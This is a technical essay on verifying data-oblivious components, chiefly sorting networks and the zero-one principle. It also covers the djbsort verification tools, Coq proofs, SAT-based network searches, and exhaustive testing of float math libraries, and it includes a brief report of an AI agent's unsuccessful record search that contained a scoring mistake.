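# Verifiable, data-oblivious components in safety-critical AI pipelines

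## Fixed computation and exhaustive verification: the basic ideas

A data-oblivious component is software or hardware that performs the same operations, in the same order and on the same memory addresses, for every input of a given size. Its output still depends on the input. Engineers value such components in safety-critical systems, where a fault can injure someone, because a fixed sequence of operations is easier to time and sometimes easier to prove correct. In an AI system, some parts have this fixed structure and others vary their work with the content of the input. At least one part is usually a learned component, whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data. What engineers can guarantee about the whole system depends on which tasks each part performs.

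### A pipeline to work with

Take a car that brakes for pedestrians. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026), a paper on requirements for machine-learning systems, describes such a system as two components: a learned pedestrian detector, and a controller with ordinary deterministic logic that brakes when the detector reports a pedestrian within a preset safety threshold. A fuller version has eight stages:

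1. The camera delivers a frame, a grid of pixel values whose size never changes.
2. A pre-filter cleans the frame, for example by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood.
3. A neural detector turns the frame into a list of boxes, each with a score for how likely it is to contain a pedestrian.
4. Duplicate removal deletes surplus boxes around one object, usually by a method called non-maximum suppression.
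5. A tracker links the detections across frames into persistent objects.
6. A controller computes a braking command from those objects.
7. A safety filter checks the command and changes it if it would break a stated constraint, such as a minimum distance to the object ahead.
8. The actuator applies the brakes.

The stages share a deadline. According to the survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), preprocessing and duplicate removal add to the delay along with the network itself. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026), the perception stages of a robot boat that collects floating waste took 248 milliseconds on average from start to finish. The neural detector took only 43 milliseconds, while a stage called extraction took about 70% of the total. A car at 50 km/h travels roughly three and a half metres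 in 248 milliseconds.

### The same steps for every input

The trace T(x) of a component on input x is the full sequence of operations it performs, together with the memory addresses it touches. The component is data-oblivious if T(x) = T(y) whenever x and y have the same size. Otherwise it is data-dependent, meaning that the values in the input can change which operations it performs, how many it performs or which addresses it touches. *Zig-zag Sort* (Goodrich, 2014) gives essentially the same definition of data-oblivious for algorithms, in which only the results of the primitive operations may differ between two inputs of the same size. *BLACKOUT* (ElAtali, Gülmez and colleagues, 2025) also states explicitly that the data may not influence control flow, that is, which instruction runs next.

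Sorting shows the difference on a small scale. A comparator puts the minimum of two values in the earlier position and the maximum in the later one. Three comparators sort three values if they act on positions 1 and 2, then on 2 and 3, then on 1 and 2 again. Quicksort instead picks one value as the pivot, splits the others into a smaller and a larger group, and repeats the procedure on each group. The table follows both methods on two inputs, with quicksort always taking the first value as its pivot.

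| Step | Comparators on (1, 2, 3) | Comparators on (2, 3, 1) | Quicksort on (1, 2, 3) | Quicksort on (2, 3, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | positions 1 and 2: no change | positions 1 and 2: no change | pivot 1; compare 2 with it: larger | pivot 2; compare 3 with it: larger |
| 2 | positions 2 and 3: no change | positions 2 and 3: now (2, 1, 3) | compare 3 with pivot 1: larger | compare 1 with pivot 2: smaller |
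| 3 | positions 1 and 2: no change | positions 1 and 2: now (1, 2, 3) | new pivot 2; compare 3 with it: larger | nothing left to do |

The two comparator columns list the same positions in the same order. The two quicksort runs also start the same way, comparing the second value and then the third with the first, but they differ at step 3. On (1, 2, 3), two values still have to be put in order, which takes another comparison, while on (2, 3, 1) the pivot has already separated them and the sort is finished. The number of comparisons varies more on longer inputs. On eight distinct values, this quicksort makes between 13 and 28, depending on their order. The simplest fixed scheme, with one comparator for every pair of positions, always makes 28. Better fixed schemes need fewer, but they still can't use fewer comparisons on an easy input than on a hard one.

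If a programmer writes the comparator as "if the first value is larger, swap them", the code contains a branch, and the swap instructions run for some inputs and not for others. To keep the trace fixed, the code has to compute both the minimum and the maximum every time and write both back. Even then, a compiler may turn this code into a branch again while optimising. *DALC-CT* (2026), a paper on checking compiled code for this property, warns that what holds in the source may not hold in the program that runs. ElAtali and colleagues go further and hold that only machine code can be data-oblivious or fail to be.

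### Fixed, bounded and correct are separate claims

Three claims about a component each need their own evidence: its operations are fixed, its running time has a bound, and its output is correct. It is easy to assume that each follows from the one before.

Removing the last comparator from the three-value sort leaves a procedure that performs the same two comparisons on every input. It is as data-oblivious as before, but it turns (2, 3, 1) into (2, 1, 3). It fails exactly when the smallest value starts in the third position, which happens in two of the six possible orders, so a tester who tried only the other four would find no fault. Fixed operations are therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for correct output. Quicksort, for example, sorts correctly even though its comparisons depend on the input.

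The worst-case execution time of a program is an upper bound on how long it can run on given hardware. A program can have such a bound even if its operations are not fixed. Quicksort's operations depend on its input, for example, but on three values it never makes more than three comparisons. In model predictive control, the controller solves a small optimisation problem at every time step, and the amount of work also varies from problem to problem. *Exact Worst-Case Execution-Time Analysis for Implicit Model Predictive Control* (2023) divides the set of all possible problems into regions within which the program always takes the same time, provided the processor starts in the same state. Timing one problem from each region on the real hardware then gives the exact worst case.

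Fixed operations make a time bound easier to derive, but the derivation still requires knowing how long each operation can take. *A Scalable Formal Verification Methodology for Data-Oblivious Hardware* (Deutschmann, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes a common shortcut in multiplier circuits: if either operand is zero, the circuit delivers its result after a single cycle. The same instruction can therefore take a different amount of time depending on its data. The paper defines data-obliviousness for hardware through control signals. The sequence of control outputs, such as the signal that a result is ready, must depend only on the control inputs and not on the data. When the researchers checked real designs against this definition, they found a violation in Ibex, a processor core that had already been extensively verified.

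Some variation in running time is unrelated to the data. ElAtali and colleagues mention changes in clock frequency and contention on the memory bus as causes. The boat's 248 milliseconds is useful, but it is an average of measurements, and a later run may be slower than any measured so far.

### Why nobody can try every input

The obvious way to establish that a component's output is always correct is to run it on every possible input and check each answer. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) calculated how long this would take for the 27-bit integer multiplier circuit in a computer at Eindhoven. The multiplier has 2^54 possible input pairs, so at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, the full test would have taken more than 10,000 years.

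Hardware has caught up with that example. LineShine, the Chinese supercomputer that TOP500 (2026) ranked first in June and that Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) still reported in first place in November, sustains 2.198 × 10^18 arithmetic operations per second. Suppose, generously, that one test costs one operation:

| Input | Possible inputs | Time to try them all |
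| --- | --- | --- |
| Two 27-bit integers | 2^54 | 8 milliseconds |
| Two 32-bit integers | 2^64 | 8 seconds |
| Three 32-bit integers | 2^96 | about 1,100 years |
| Eight 32-bit integers | 2^256 | about 1.7 × 10^51 years |

Brute force becomes infeasible somewhere between two and three input integers, and no plausible improvement in hardware would move that limit far. Even eight integers is a tiny input. A modest 640 by 480 colour frame, with three 8-bit values per pixel, has 2^7,372,800 possibilities.

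The remaining option is to test a sample of inputs, which Dijkstra considered inadequate. The multiplier would perform only a negligible fraction of its possible multiplications over its lifetime, but nobody knows in advance which ones, so all of them have to be right. A sample can miss whole classes of critical inputs. Dijkstra also noted that small doubts about each component add up quickly in a program with many parts. If each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with a probability of about p^N. For example, if each of eight pipeline stages has a 99% chance of being correct and their faults are independent, the whole pipeline has about a 92% chance of being correct.

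### Two ways round, and what both of them need

Exhaustive verification means showing that a property holds for every possible input, either by testing them all or by proving that a smaller set suffices. It is possible in two situations.

A component's structure can support a theorem that reduces the number of tests needed. A tester who looks only at a mechanism's inputs and outputs has no way to check it except testing. In the lecture *On the reliability of programs*, Dijkstra recommended studying the inside until one can argue that if certain cases work, all the others must work too. Sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparators that sort every input of a given length, are an unusually clean example. By the zero-one principle, a sequence of comparators on eight positions that correctly sorts all 256 arrangements of zeros and ones also sorts any eight integers. For 32-bit integers,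 this reduces the number of tests from 2^256 to 2^8. The reduction depends on the network's structure, since an arbitrary program could pass the same 256 tests and still fail whenever a 7 appears in the input. The timing analysis for model predictive control uses similar reasoning, so that one measurement covers a whole region of problems.

The other situation is when the input domain, the set of all inputs a component can receive, is small enough to enumerate. For a function with a finite input domain, testing every input is a proof. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* presents this as an exception to Dijkstra's remark of nearly the same wording. The domain also has to be small, as the multiplier shows. A component that combines two 8-bit sensor readings has 65,536 possible inputs, which a laptop can test almost instantly.

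Either way, somebody has to say what counts as a right answer. A specification is an exact statement of which outputs are correct for which inputs. For sorting it has two halves: the output must be in ascending order, and it must contain the same values as the input. The second half is easy to forget, and without it a program that always returns eight zeros would pass. (A comparator only moves values around, so a sorting network satisfies that half automatically.)

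Nobody has such a statement for the pedestrian detector. "Draw a box around every pedestrian" leaves open whether to box a person half hidden behind a van, a life-size figure on a poster or a reflection in a shop window. Even if someone could run the detector on every possible frame, they would have nothing to check the outputs against. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this the "specification bottleneck", because verification requires properties to verify, and safety requirements for systems with learned parts are rarely written as complete formal specifications. The paper proposes having large general-purpose models draft requirements, then vetting them with consistency checks, empirical evidence and human review. Narrower properties are already easy to write down, such as that every box lies inside the frame, but a detector can satisfy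 that property and still miss every pedestrian.

### Where fixed-structure design came from

The first builders of fixed-structure machines wanted speed and cheap circuitry. O'Connor and Nelson's patent *Sorting system with n-line sorting switch*, filed in February 1957 and issued in 1962, describes equipment for sorting records on a rotating magnetic drum. Its basic part is a switch with two inputs and two outputs that compares two records bit by bit as they stream through. The switch avoided the extra storage that merging records from tape, a common method at the time, needed to hold both records during the comparison. They wired these switches together into larger sorters. The three-input version has the same pattern of three comparators as the table above and outputs the highest record first.

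Real-time programmers worried instead about code that runs too long. Holzmann's *The Power of 10* (2006) set out ten rules for safety-critical software at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Every loop must have a fixed upper bound that a checking tool can prove. Functions may not call themselves, directly or indirectly, and programs may not allocate new memory after start-up. A loop may traverse a list of varying length if exceeding a preset limit triggers an error. The rules therefore require bounded work, which is a weaker condition than fixed work. The usual quicksort breaks them because it calls itself, but a version that uses provably bounded loops instead could comply and still be data-dependent.

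The strictest demands came from cryptography, where an attacker who can time a program may learn something about its secrets. Cryptographers call their remedy constant-time code, which ElAtali and colleagues consider a misnomer. The time may vary, as Deutschmann and colleagues also explain, so long as it depends only on public information. The condition covers only secret values, so it is narrower than data-obliviousness for all inputs of a given size. *TENNOR* (2026) applies it to neural networks by requiring that branches, loop bounds and memory indices not depend on secret data.

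Cryptography also brought sorting networks back into everyday software. Classic McEliece and NTRU Prime, two encryption schemes designed to withstand quantum computers, both sort data, and a sort whose running time varied with the data would leak information about it. Daniel J. Bernstein released djbsort, a library for such uses, in 2018. The library runs a sorting network that Ken Batcher published in 1968 and includes tools for verifying the compiled program, as *Fast sorting, branchless by design* describes.

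## Sorting networks: testing zeros and ones to cover every input

A comparator's action depends only on which of its two values is larger, so doubling every input to a sorting network doesn't change which exchanges it makes. The zero-one principle goes further and replaces each value with a single bit that records whether the value reaches some threshold. Testing with these bits catches any sorting mistake, provided the tester tries every threshold.

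### The principle and its proof

A min-max program is a fixed computation built only from minimum and maximum operations. Every sorting network is a min-max program, since each comparator computes one minimum and one maximum. The zero-one principle is the theorem that a min-max program sorts all inputs if it sorts all inputs made of zeros and ones.

Its proof uses non-decreasing functions, meaning functions f for which x ≤ y implies f(x) ≤ f(y). For any such f,

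f(min(x, y)) = min(f(x), f(y)) and f(max(x, y)) = max(f(x), f(y)).

To see why, suppose x ≤ y. Then min(x, y) is x, so the left side of the first equation is f(x). Since f(x) ≤ f(y), the right side is f(x) too. The same argument works for the maximum, and for y ≤ x. A min-max program P is a series of these operations, so we can apply the equations to each operation in turn. Therefore, applying f to every input before running P gives the same result as applying f to every output afterward.

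Suppose P mis-sorts some input, so that it outputs a value u directly ahead of a smaller value v. Let f(z) be 1 if z ≥ u and 0 otherwise. This function is non-decreasing, and applying it to each input value gives a binary input. Given that input, P outputs a 1 where it had output u and a 0 where it had output v, so it mis-sorts the binary input too. A program that sorts every binary input therefore sorts every input.

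For a sorting network, that completes the proof, because comparators only move values around. A general min-max program can also copy one value and lose another. For example, a program that outputs min(a, b) twice always produces an ordered list, but the list is wrong whenever a and b differ. The documentation of djbsort, Bernstein's sorting library, rules out such errors by counting ones. If a program outputs the right number of ones on every binary input, then for every threshold, the output has as many values at or above it as the input does, so each value occurs equally often in both. A tester should therefore compare each output with the correct sorted string, not just check that no 1 comes before a 0. On the input 01, the program that copies the minimum outputs 00, which is in order but doesn't match the correct output, 01.

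### Sixteen cases for four inputs

Bundala, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal-Depth Sorting Networks*, give an example network with five comparators: (1,2), (3,4), (1,3), (2,4), (2,3). The first two sort the two halves of the input. Then (1,3) moves the overall minimum to position 1, (2,4) moves the overall maximum to position 4, and (2,3) puts the two middle values in order. Comparators that share no position can run at the same time, so hardware needs only three steps. The network's size is its number of comparators, five, and its depth is its number of steps, three.

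Once the halves are in order, only the number of ones in each half matters, so the 16 binary inputs fall into nine groups.

| Binary inputs | After (1,2)(3,4) | After (1,3)(2,4) | After (2,3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0000 | 0000 | 0000 | 0000 |
| 0001, 0010 | 0001 | 0001 | 0001 |
| 0011 | 0011 | 0011 | 0011 |
| 0100, 1000 | 0100 | 0001 | 0001 |
| 0101, 0110, 1001, 1010 | 0101 | 0101 | 0011 |
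| 0111, 1011 | 0111 | 0111 | 0111 |
| 1100 | 1100 | 0011 | 0011 |
| 1101, 1110 | 1101 | 0111 | 0111 |
| 1111 | 1111 | 1111 | 1111 |

Every string in the last column is in order, so the network sorts any four values whatever.

Without the last comparator, the third column becomes the output. It is wrong in only one row, so exactly four binary inputs expose the fault: 0101, 0110, 1001 and 1010. The shortened network also missorts ordinary numbers. For example, it turns (5, 9, 2, 7) into (2, 7, 5, 9), with 7 ahead of 5. Thresholding that input at 7 gives 0101, one of the four binary inputs that expose the fault.

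Counting a network's distinct outputs also shows whether it sorts, without checking the order of any output. *Sorting Networks* (2015) proves that a comparator network on n inputs sorts if and only if its outputs on all binary inputs form exactly n + 1 different strings. The n + 1 sorted strings, one for each possible number of ones, always appear among the outputs because comparators leave a sorted input unchanged. Any additional string must therefore be unsorted. The full four-input network has five different outputs, while the shortened one has six and so does not sort.

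### How many tests are enough

Sorted inputs always come through unchanged, so a tester can skip them, which leaves 2^n − n − 1 binary inputs. Parberry explains in *On the Computational Complexity of Optimal Sorting Network Verification* that for each unsorted binary string, there is a network that sorts every other binary string but fails on that one, so a tester who skipped any of them could pass a faulty network.

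Testing with permutations of n distinct values takes fewer inputs than testing with binary strings, because each permutation covers several strings. For example, thresholding (2, 4, 1, 3) at 2, 3 and 4 gives 1101, 0101 and 0100, and a network that sorts the permutation must sort all three. Let h be n/2 rounded down. There are C(n, h) binary strings with exactly h ones, and all but the sorted one must be covered. Each permutation covers only one string with h ones, so at least C(n, h) − 1 permutations are necessary.

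C(n, h) − 1 permutations are also sufficient. A classical construction divides all binary strings of length n into C(n, h) chains, in which each string keeps the 1s of the string before it and adds one more. One chain can consist of the sorted strings, which need no test, and each of the others extends to a permutation. For four inputs, these five permutations suffice: (4, 1, 2, 3), (2, 4, 1, 3), (3, 2, 4, 1), (4, 3, 2, 1) and (1, 4, 3, 2). The shortened network sorts the reversed list, (4, 3, 2, 1), which a hurried tester would probably try first, but fails on the other four.

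| Inputs | All permutations | Unsorted binary inputs | Fewest permutations needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 24 | 11 | 5 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 247 | 69 |
| 16 | 2.1 × 10^13 | 65,519 | 12,869 |
| 31 | 8.2 × 10^33 | 2,147,483,616 | 300,540,194 |
| 64 | 1.3 × 10^89 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 1.8 × 10^18 |

In practice, binary tests are usually quicker even though there are more of them. On single bits, minimum is logical AND and maximum is logical OR, so a processor can pack 64 binary tests into one machine word and run them together. For a network of 180 comparators on 31 inputs, all 2^31 tests then take about 12 billion such operations, which run in seconds.

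Both counts still grow exponentially, and a cleverer method is unlikely to avoid this for every network. Parberry proved that checking whether an arbitrary network sorts every input is co-NP-complete, so no method can do it in polynomial time for all networks unless P = NP. The proof translates a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle has n variables and n clauses of three variables each, with every variable in exactly three clauses. A solution is a set of variables that includes exactly one from each clause. The network has five input lines per variable and sorts everything except the binary inputs that encode a solution, so it is a sorting network exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

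Parberry's hardness result holds even for networks whose depth exceeds the minimum by only about 4 log n, so we can't assume that the hard cases are all wasteful designs that nobody would build. Knowing how a network was constructed makes verification easier.

### Merging needs far fewer tests

A merging network combines two sorted lists into one sorted list. It has few possible binary inputs, because a sorted binary list of length r can take only r + 1 forms. Testing a network that merges three values with five takes 4 × 6 = 24 binary inputs, compared with 247 for a network that sorts eight values.

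Larger numbers bring it down further. The djbsort documentation gives four tests that settle the three-and-five case completely:

| List of three | List of five |
| --- | --- |
| 0, 1, 2 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| 0, 1, 7 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 0, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 5, 6, 7 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 |

Thresholding shows why these four tests suffice. It turns values at or above a threshold into ones and the rest into zeros. For the pair 0, 1, 7 and 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, lowering the threshold from 8 to 2 turns the 7 into a one first, then the five values in the long list, one at a time. This pair therefore covers every binary case in which the short list contains exactly one 1. The other three pairs cover the cases with zero, two and three ones in the short list. In general, a network that merges a list of length r with one at least as long needs r + 1 tests.

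Even an argument this short can contain an error. The documentation credits the idea to Chung and Ravikumar. Their *Bounds on the size of test sets for sorting and related networks* (1990) gave a test set that was too small by one. *Optimal Conclusive Sets for Comparator Networks* by Even, Levi and Litman (2007) gave a correct set.

The same saving applies to a sorting program made entirely of merges. A single value is already in order, so if every merge is correct, each stage produces correctly ordered lists for the next. A balanced merge sort of 1,024 values contains 1,023 merges, which need 6,143 tests in total. The same program would need about 1.8 × 10^308 tests if it were treated as an arbitrary network on 1,024 inputs.

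### Medians and voters

Sorting is not the only job for min-max programs. The median of three values is

median(a, b, c) = max(min(a, b), min(max(a, b), c)),

and the median of any odd number of values is the middle output of a sorting network. On zeros and ones the median is the majority, which is why *Towards Simpler Sorting Networks and Monotone Circuits for Majority* (2023) can treat the two subjects together.

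The principle carries over with almost the same proof. Suppose a min-max program should output the median m but outputs y on some input. If y is larger than m, we replace every value of at least y with 1 and the rest with 0. The program then outputs 1 on this binary input, but the median is 0. If y is smaller than m, we use m as the threshold instead, and the program outputs 0 when the median is 1. Checking the program on all binary inputs therefore proves it correct for all values.

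Some of these tests are redundant, because raising an input can never lower the output of a min-max program. If a nine-input program gives 0 on every string with four ones, it must also give 0 on every string with fewer. Likewise, if it gives 1 on every string with five ones, it must also give 1 on every string with more. Only the strings with four or five ones need testing, which leaves 126 + 126 = 252 tests.

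In the braking pipeline, the pre-filter could replace each pixel with the median of the three-by-three block around it. Nine 8-bit values have 2^72 combinations, about 4.7 × 10^21, and 252 tests cover all of them. The filter runs the same small program at every pixel, so those tests cover every possible frame except for the edge pixels, which have fewer neighbours and need their own rule. Passing these tests guarantees that each output is the median, but not that a median is suitable here. A bright line one pixel wide fills only three of the nine positions in its block, so even a correct filter erases it. A distant lamp post could disappear that way.

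A mid-value voter takes readings from three redundant sensors and outputs the middle one. Testing it takes at most eight binary inputs, or six without 000 and 111. These tests cover all 2^96 combinations of three 32-bit readings, which are too many to test individually.

### Where the principle stops

Neither addition nor multiplication commutes with thresholding. With a threshold of 5, the sum 3 + 4 = 7 becomes 1, but thresholding 3 and 4 before adding gives 0 + 0 = 0. Similarly, the product 2 × 3 = 6 becomes 1, but thresholding 2 and 3 before multiplying gives 0 × 0 = 0.

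A data-oblivious program can sort every input of zeros and ones and still fail on other numbers. For example, suppose a program takes two inputs, a and b, and outputs ab and a + b − ab. On zeros and ones, these formulas equal the minimum and the maximum, so the program sorts all four binary inputs. On (2, 3), it outputs (6, −1). The program is as data-oblivious as any sorting network because it performs the same operations for every input. Zero-one tests are also insufficient to verify a filter that averages pixels or the weighted sums in a neural network.

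*Beyond 0-1* (Kent and Pattichis, 2023) covers data-oblivious hardware that sorts three or more values in a single stage. Binary inputs can't validate even a three-value unit of this kind, although it only compares values, because three bits can't take three different values and so can't produce every ordering. The unit has to be tested on every ordering. For whole networks made from such units, Kent and Pattichis found much smaller test sets. With 12 inputs, theirs has fewer than 480 tests, over a million times fewer than the 12! possible permutations.

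The values must also have a consistent order, which a detector's scores might lack. The scores are usually floating-point numbers, which include a value called NaN ("not a number") that results from operations such as 0/0. Any test of whether NaN is larger or smaller than another number is false. Suppose a comparator swaps two values when the first is larger, and the three-comparator sort receives (2, NaN, 1). Every comparison is false, so nothing moves and 2 stays ahead of 1. An engineer can avoid this by rejecting NaN beforehand or by converting the scores to integers.

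Some fixed-time methods are not guaranteed to sort. *Randomized Shellsort* (Goodrich, 2009) compares pairs chosen at random, without looking at the data. Its running time is always proportional to n log n, which is faster than the n log² n of Batcher's networks for large n, but it fails on any given input with a small probability, at most 1/n^b for a constant b ≥ 1. Checking the output and repeating the sort if necessary removes the failures, but the running time is then no longer fixed. One could also freeze the random choices, which gives an ordinary comparator network. Checking whether that network sorts every input is the hard problem that Parberry studied, because random pairs have no merges to test separately.

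### From a compiled program back to min and max

The sortverif toolkit that comes with djbsort starts from the machine code that runs on the processor, not from a diagram of the sorting network. For a given length n, it checks that the compiled library sorts all 2^(32n) possible arrays of n 32-bit integers and all 2^(64n) possible arrays of n 64-bit integers.

A tool called `unroll` first runs the compiled code on symbols instead of numbers. It uses angr, a binary analysis program, to translate each machine instruction into simple arithmetic. Because the input length is fixed, the result is a list of arithmetic operations on n unknown inputs, with no loops.

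That list contains subtractions, shifts and bitwise operations, but no minimum or maximum operations. In its portable C code, djbsort computes b − a, corrects the sign for overflow and copies the sign bit across a whole word. The word is then all ones if b is smaller and all zeros otherwise, and the code uses it to swap a and b or leave them in place, without a branch. The second tool, `minmax`, uses rewrite rules to recover minimum and maximum operations from such patterns. One rule replaces "not S ≤ T" with "T < S", while longer rules replace a whole pattern with a minimum. The tool reports an error unless only minimum and maximum operations remain.

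Correct code can fail at this stage. In early experiments on 32-bit ARM processors, sortverif rejected code that sorted 64-bit integers. The compiler had split each 64-bit subtraction into two 32-bit ones with a borrow between them, and `minmax` didn't recognise the result. A few new rules fixed this for code compiled with gcc, but code compiled with clang still failed and needed more rules.

The third tool, `decompose`, traces how values flow through the min-max program and splits it into what look like merges. The lists being merged may be interleaved or reversed, as they often are in code written for speed. The tool then tests each merge on a short set of inputs like the one above. If every merge passes, the program sorts every array of its input length. A fourth tool, `verifymany`, repeats the process for a range of lengths.

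The following timings come from a server with two 64-core AMD processors, running 128 checks at a time. Each run covered four implementations: a fast and a portable version for each of 32-bit and 64-bit integers.

| Array lengths | Checks, all successful | djbsort of January 2026 | djbsort of February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 64 | 260 | 39 seconds | 22 seconds |
| 0 to 256 | 1,028 | 5 min 33 s | 3 min 37 s |
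| 0 to 1,024 | 4,100 | 2 h 4 min | 1 h 11 min |

The longest run of the February version used about 160 hours of processor time. For length 1,024 alone, checking the fast version compiled with gcc took 169 seconds for 32-bit integers and 335 seconds for 64-bit ones. Memory becomes a problem at greater lengths. According to djbsort's documentation, length 8,192 took more than 512 gigabytes. The checking happens during development, so the finished product doesn't need this time or memory.

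A successful check still depends on the tools being correct. A missing rewrite rule only causes a false alarm, but a wrong rule could turn faulty code into a correct-looking min-max program. `minmax` therefore tests each rewrite on a random input, which catches crude errors but misses rare ones. A separate script checks the rules with an SMT solver, a program that reasons about all possible values at once. In the documentation's example, the solver quickly finds the single 128-bit value for which a rule is false, which random tests would almost never find.

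No comparable check covers angr. If it mistranslated an instruction, the result would probably not reduce to clean minimum and maximum operations, and the check would fail. This has not been proven, however, and the June 2026 release adds a patch to angr so that it can handle more instructions. The code of `decompose` and the processor that runs the program must also be trusted. The check does not establish whether each instruction takes constant time. Every new compiler version produces new machine code, so someone has to run the whole check again.

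### Proofs that cover every length

A proof about a construction can cover infinitely many lengths. In *A Formalisation of Algorithms for Sorting Network*, Théry (2022) used Coq, a proof assistant that checks every proof step mechanically, to prove that three recursive constructions sort for every length that is a power of two. The constructions are Batcher's odd-even merge sort, the bitonic sort and an exchange sort described by Knuth. For length 2^m, each network has m(m + 1)/2 steps, or 55 for 1,024 values.

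The zero-one principle keeps Théry's proofs short. Théry first proved the principle in both directions for any ordered set, then argued almost entirely about zeros and ones. In the bitonic sort, for example, the crucial step compares each position in the top half with the matching position in the bottom half. A binary input to this step changes between 0 and 1 at most twice along its length. Checking where those changes can fall shows that, after the step, either the top half is all zeros or the bottom half is all ones, and the other half again changes at most twice. Repeating the step on smaller and smaller pieces sorts the list. The same argument for arbitrary integers would involve far more cases. The whole development, including general additions to Coq's library, is about 2,600 lines long.

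Théry's theorems concern networks as mathematical objects, so a programmer can still implement a proved network incorrectly. sortverif would catch that error for the lengths someone checks, including those that aren't powers of two. Théry's proofs require trust in Coq's small proof-checking core, while sortverif requires trust in a large tool for analysing binaries. A project with enough time could use both.

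Showing that a network is the smallest possible takes much more work, because it means ruling out every smaller one. For nine inputs the minimum is 25 comparators, and there are about 2 × 10^37 ways to arrange 24 comparators. A search that discarded equivalent networks ruled out all of these arrangements, using more than ten years of processor time across 288 parallel threads. The search program was so heavily optimised that its developers wanted a more trustworthy confirmation of the result.

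In *Formalizing Size-Optimal Sorting Networks*, Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp (2015) therefore formalised the theory in Coq and extracted a checking program from it. The work exposed minor gaps in the earlier handwritten proofs. The checker reads 27 gigabytes of hints from the log of the original search, but it verifies each hint and ignores any that is wrong, so errors in the search program can't make it accept a false result. This first version could handle eight inputs but would have needed an estimated 20 years for nine. After the improvements in *Optimizing a Certified Proof Checker for a Large-Scale Computer-Generated Proof* (Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp, 2015), it confirmed the nine-input result in about a week. *An Answer to the Bose–Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels* (Harder, 2020) later proved that the minimum is 35 comparators for 11 inputs and 39 for 12.

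### Searching by guesswork, checking exactly

For more inputs, people look for better networks without knowing how good a network can be. They can use even unreliable search methods, because any network that passes all the binary tests is correct.

In *Faster Sorting Networks for 17, 19 and 20 Inputs* (2014), Ehlers and Müller checked networks during the search by using two SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to satisfy a logical formula. The first solver finds a network that sorts a small set of binary inputs. The second looks for an input that this network fails to sort. If it finds one, that input joins the set and the first solver runs again. If no such input exists, the network sorts every input. The first solver often produces a correct network from only a few inputs.

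In November 2025, Wang's *Depth-13 Sorting Networks for 28 Channels* reduced the best known depth for 27 and 28 inputs from 14 to 13. Wang started by stacking the first five steps of a 16-input network on those of a 12-input network, preferring openings with the fewest different outputs on binary inputs because a network that sorts n inputs has only n + 1. The search then built a sixth step by adding one comparator and its mirror image at a time, keeping the 64 most promising candidates after each addition. A SAT solver filled in the remaining seven steps for all eight candidates that Wang gave it, and the whole computation took less than 20 minutes on a Mac mini.

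Almost every choice in this search was a guess, including the split into 16 and 12, the mirror symmetry, and the preference for few outputs. A bad guess could have prevented Wang from finding a network, but it couldn't have made an incorrect network pass the test. Wang lists every comparator, so anyone can run the network on all 2^28 binary inputs, about 268 million. Nobody knows whether 13 is the minimum depth, since the best proven lower bound is 10. Bundala and colleagues had settled the minimum depth for 11 to 16 inputs by narrowing the possible opening layers to a manageable number and using a SAT solver to rule out each one.

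*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes an AI agent that chooses a problem, writes a program to check solutions, searches for a better one and reports the result without human help. In October 2026, Ganesan pointed it at Dobbelaere's *Smallest and fastest sorting networks for a given number of inputs*, a public list of records. The agent tried to beat the size record for 31 inputs, where the smallest known network has 180 comparators and the proved lower bound is 141. Its checking program ran each candidate on all 2^31 binary inputs in about 15 seconds. A second agent then tried to fool the checker with 23 invalid solutions, and the checker rejected them all.

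The search failed to beat the record of 180 comparators, and two of its six runs ended without searching. The best attempt used 179 comparators and left one binary input unsorted. Ordinary testing could easily have missed this input, since a million random binary inputs would have had about a 1 in 2,000 chance of including it. Each random permutation would have had between a 1 in 31 and a 1 in 300 million chance of exposing the fault, depending on how many ones the bad input contains. After 2 hours and 38 minutes and $7.59 in model costs, the system reported no improvement.

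The exact check didn't protect against a scoring error. The agent that set up the task reversed the scoring range, so larger networks scored higher. A 186-comparator network received the top score of 1.0, the record of 180 received 0.455, and a correct network with 179 would have received 0.364. The checker's calibration, the attempt to fool it and the independent recheck of the final answer did not reveal the error. It didn't affect the outcome because no run submitted a larger network, but if a run had found a correct network with 179 comparators, the system would have ranked it below the record and left it out of the report.

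## Small input domains: checking every case one by one

Sorting networks need the zero-one principle because they have too many possible inputs to try. Some other components have so few inputs that a tester can run every one and compare each output with the right answer. This works whatever the component's internal design, so a tester can check even a neural network this way if its input domain is small and its correct outputs are specified.

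### Every 32-bit float

Excluding infinities and NaNs, there are 2^32 − 2^24 single-precision (32-bit) floating-point numbers, about 4.3 billion, so a computer can evaluate a sine or a logarithm on every one. Each input also has an exactly specified correct result. *A Novel Approach to Generate Correctly Rounded Math Libraries* (Lim, Aanjaneya and colleagues, 2020) defines the correctly rounded result as the value that real-number arithmetic would give, rounded to the target format. Testers usually get these reference values from MPFR, a library that can calculate to hundreds of bits of precision.

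Lim and colleagues found that the base-2 logarithm in glibc, the GNU C library, was wrong on more than 14 million floats. Intel's version was wrong on 276. Lim and Nagarakatte (2021), in *RLIBM-32*, then counted the wrong results for ten functions, including these five:

| Function | glibc, single precision | Intel, single precision | glibc, double precision rounded to a float |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
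| Natural logarithm | 420,000 | 1,060 | 5 |
| Base-10 logarithm | 30 million | 150,000 | 1 |
| Exponential | 170,000 | 250,000 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic sine | 71 million | 250,000 | 2 |
| Hyperbolic cosine | 18 million | 140,000 | 0 |

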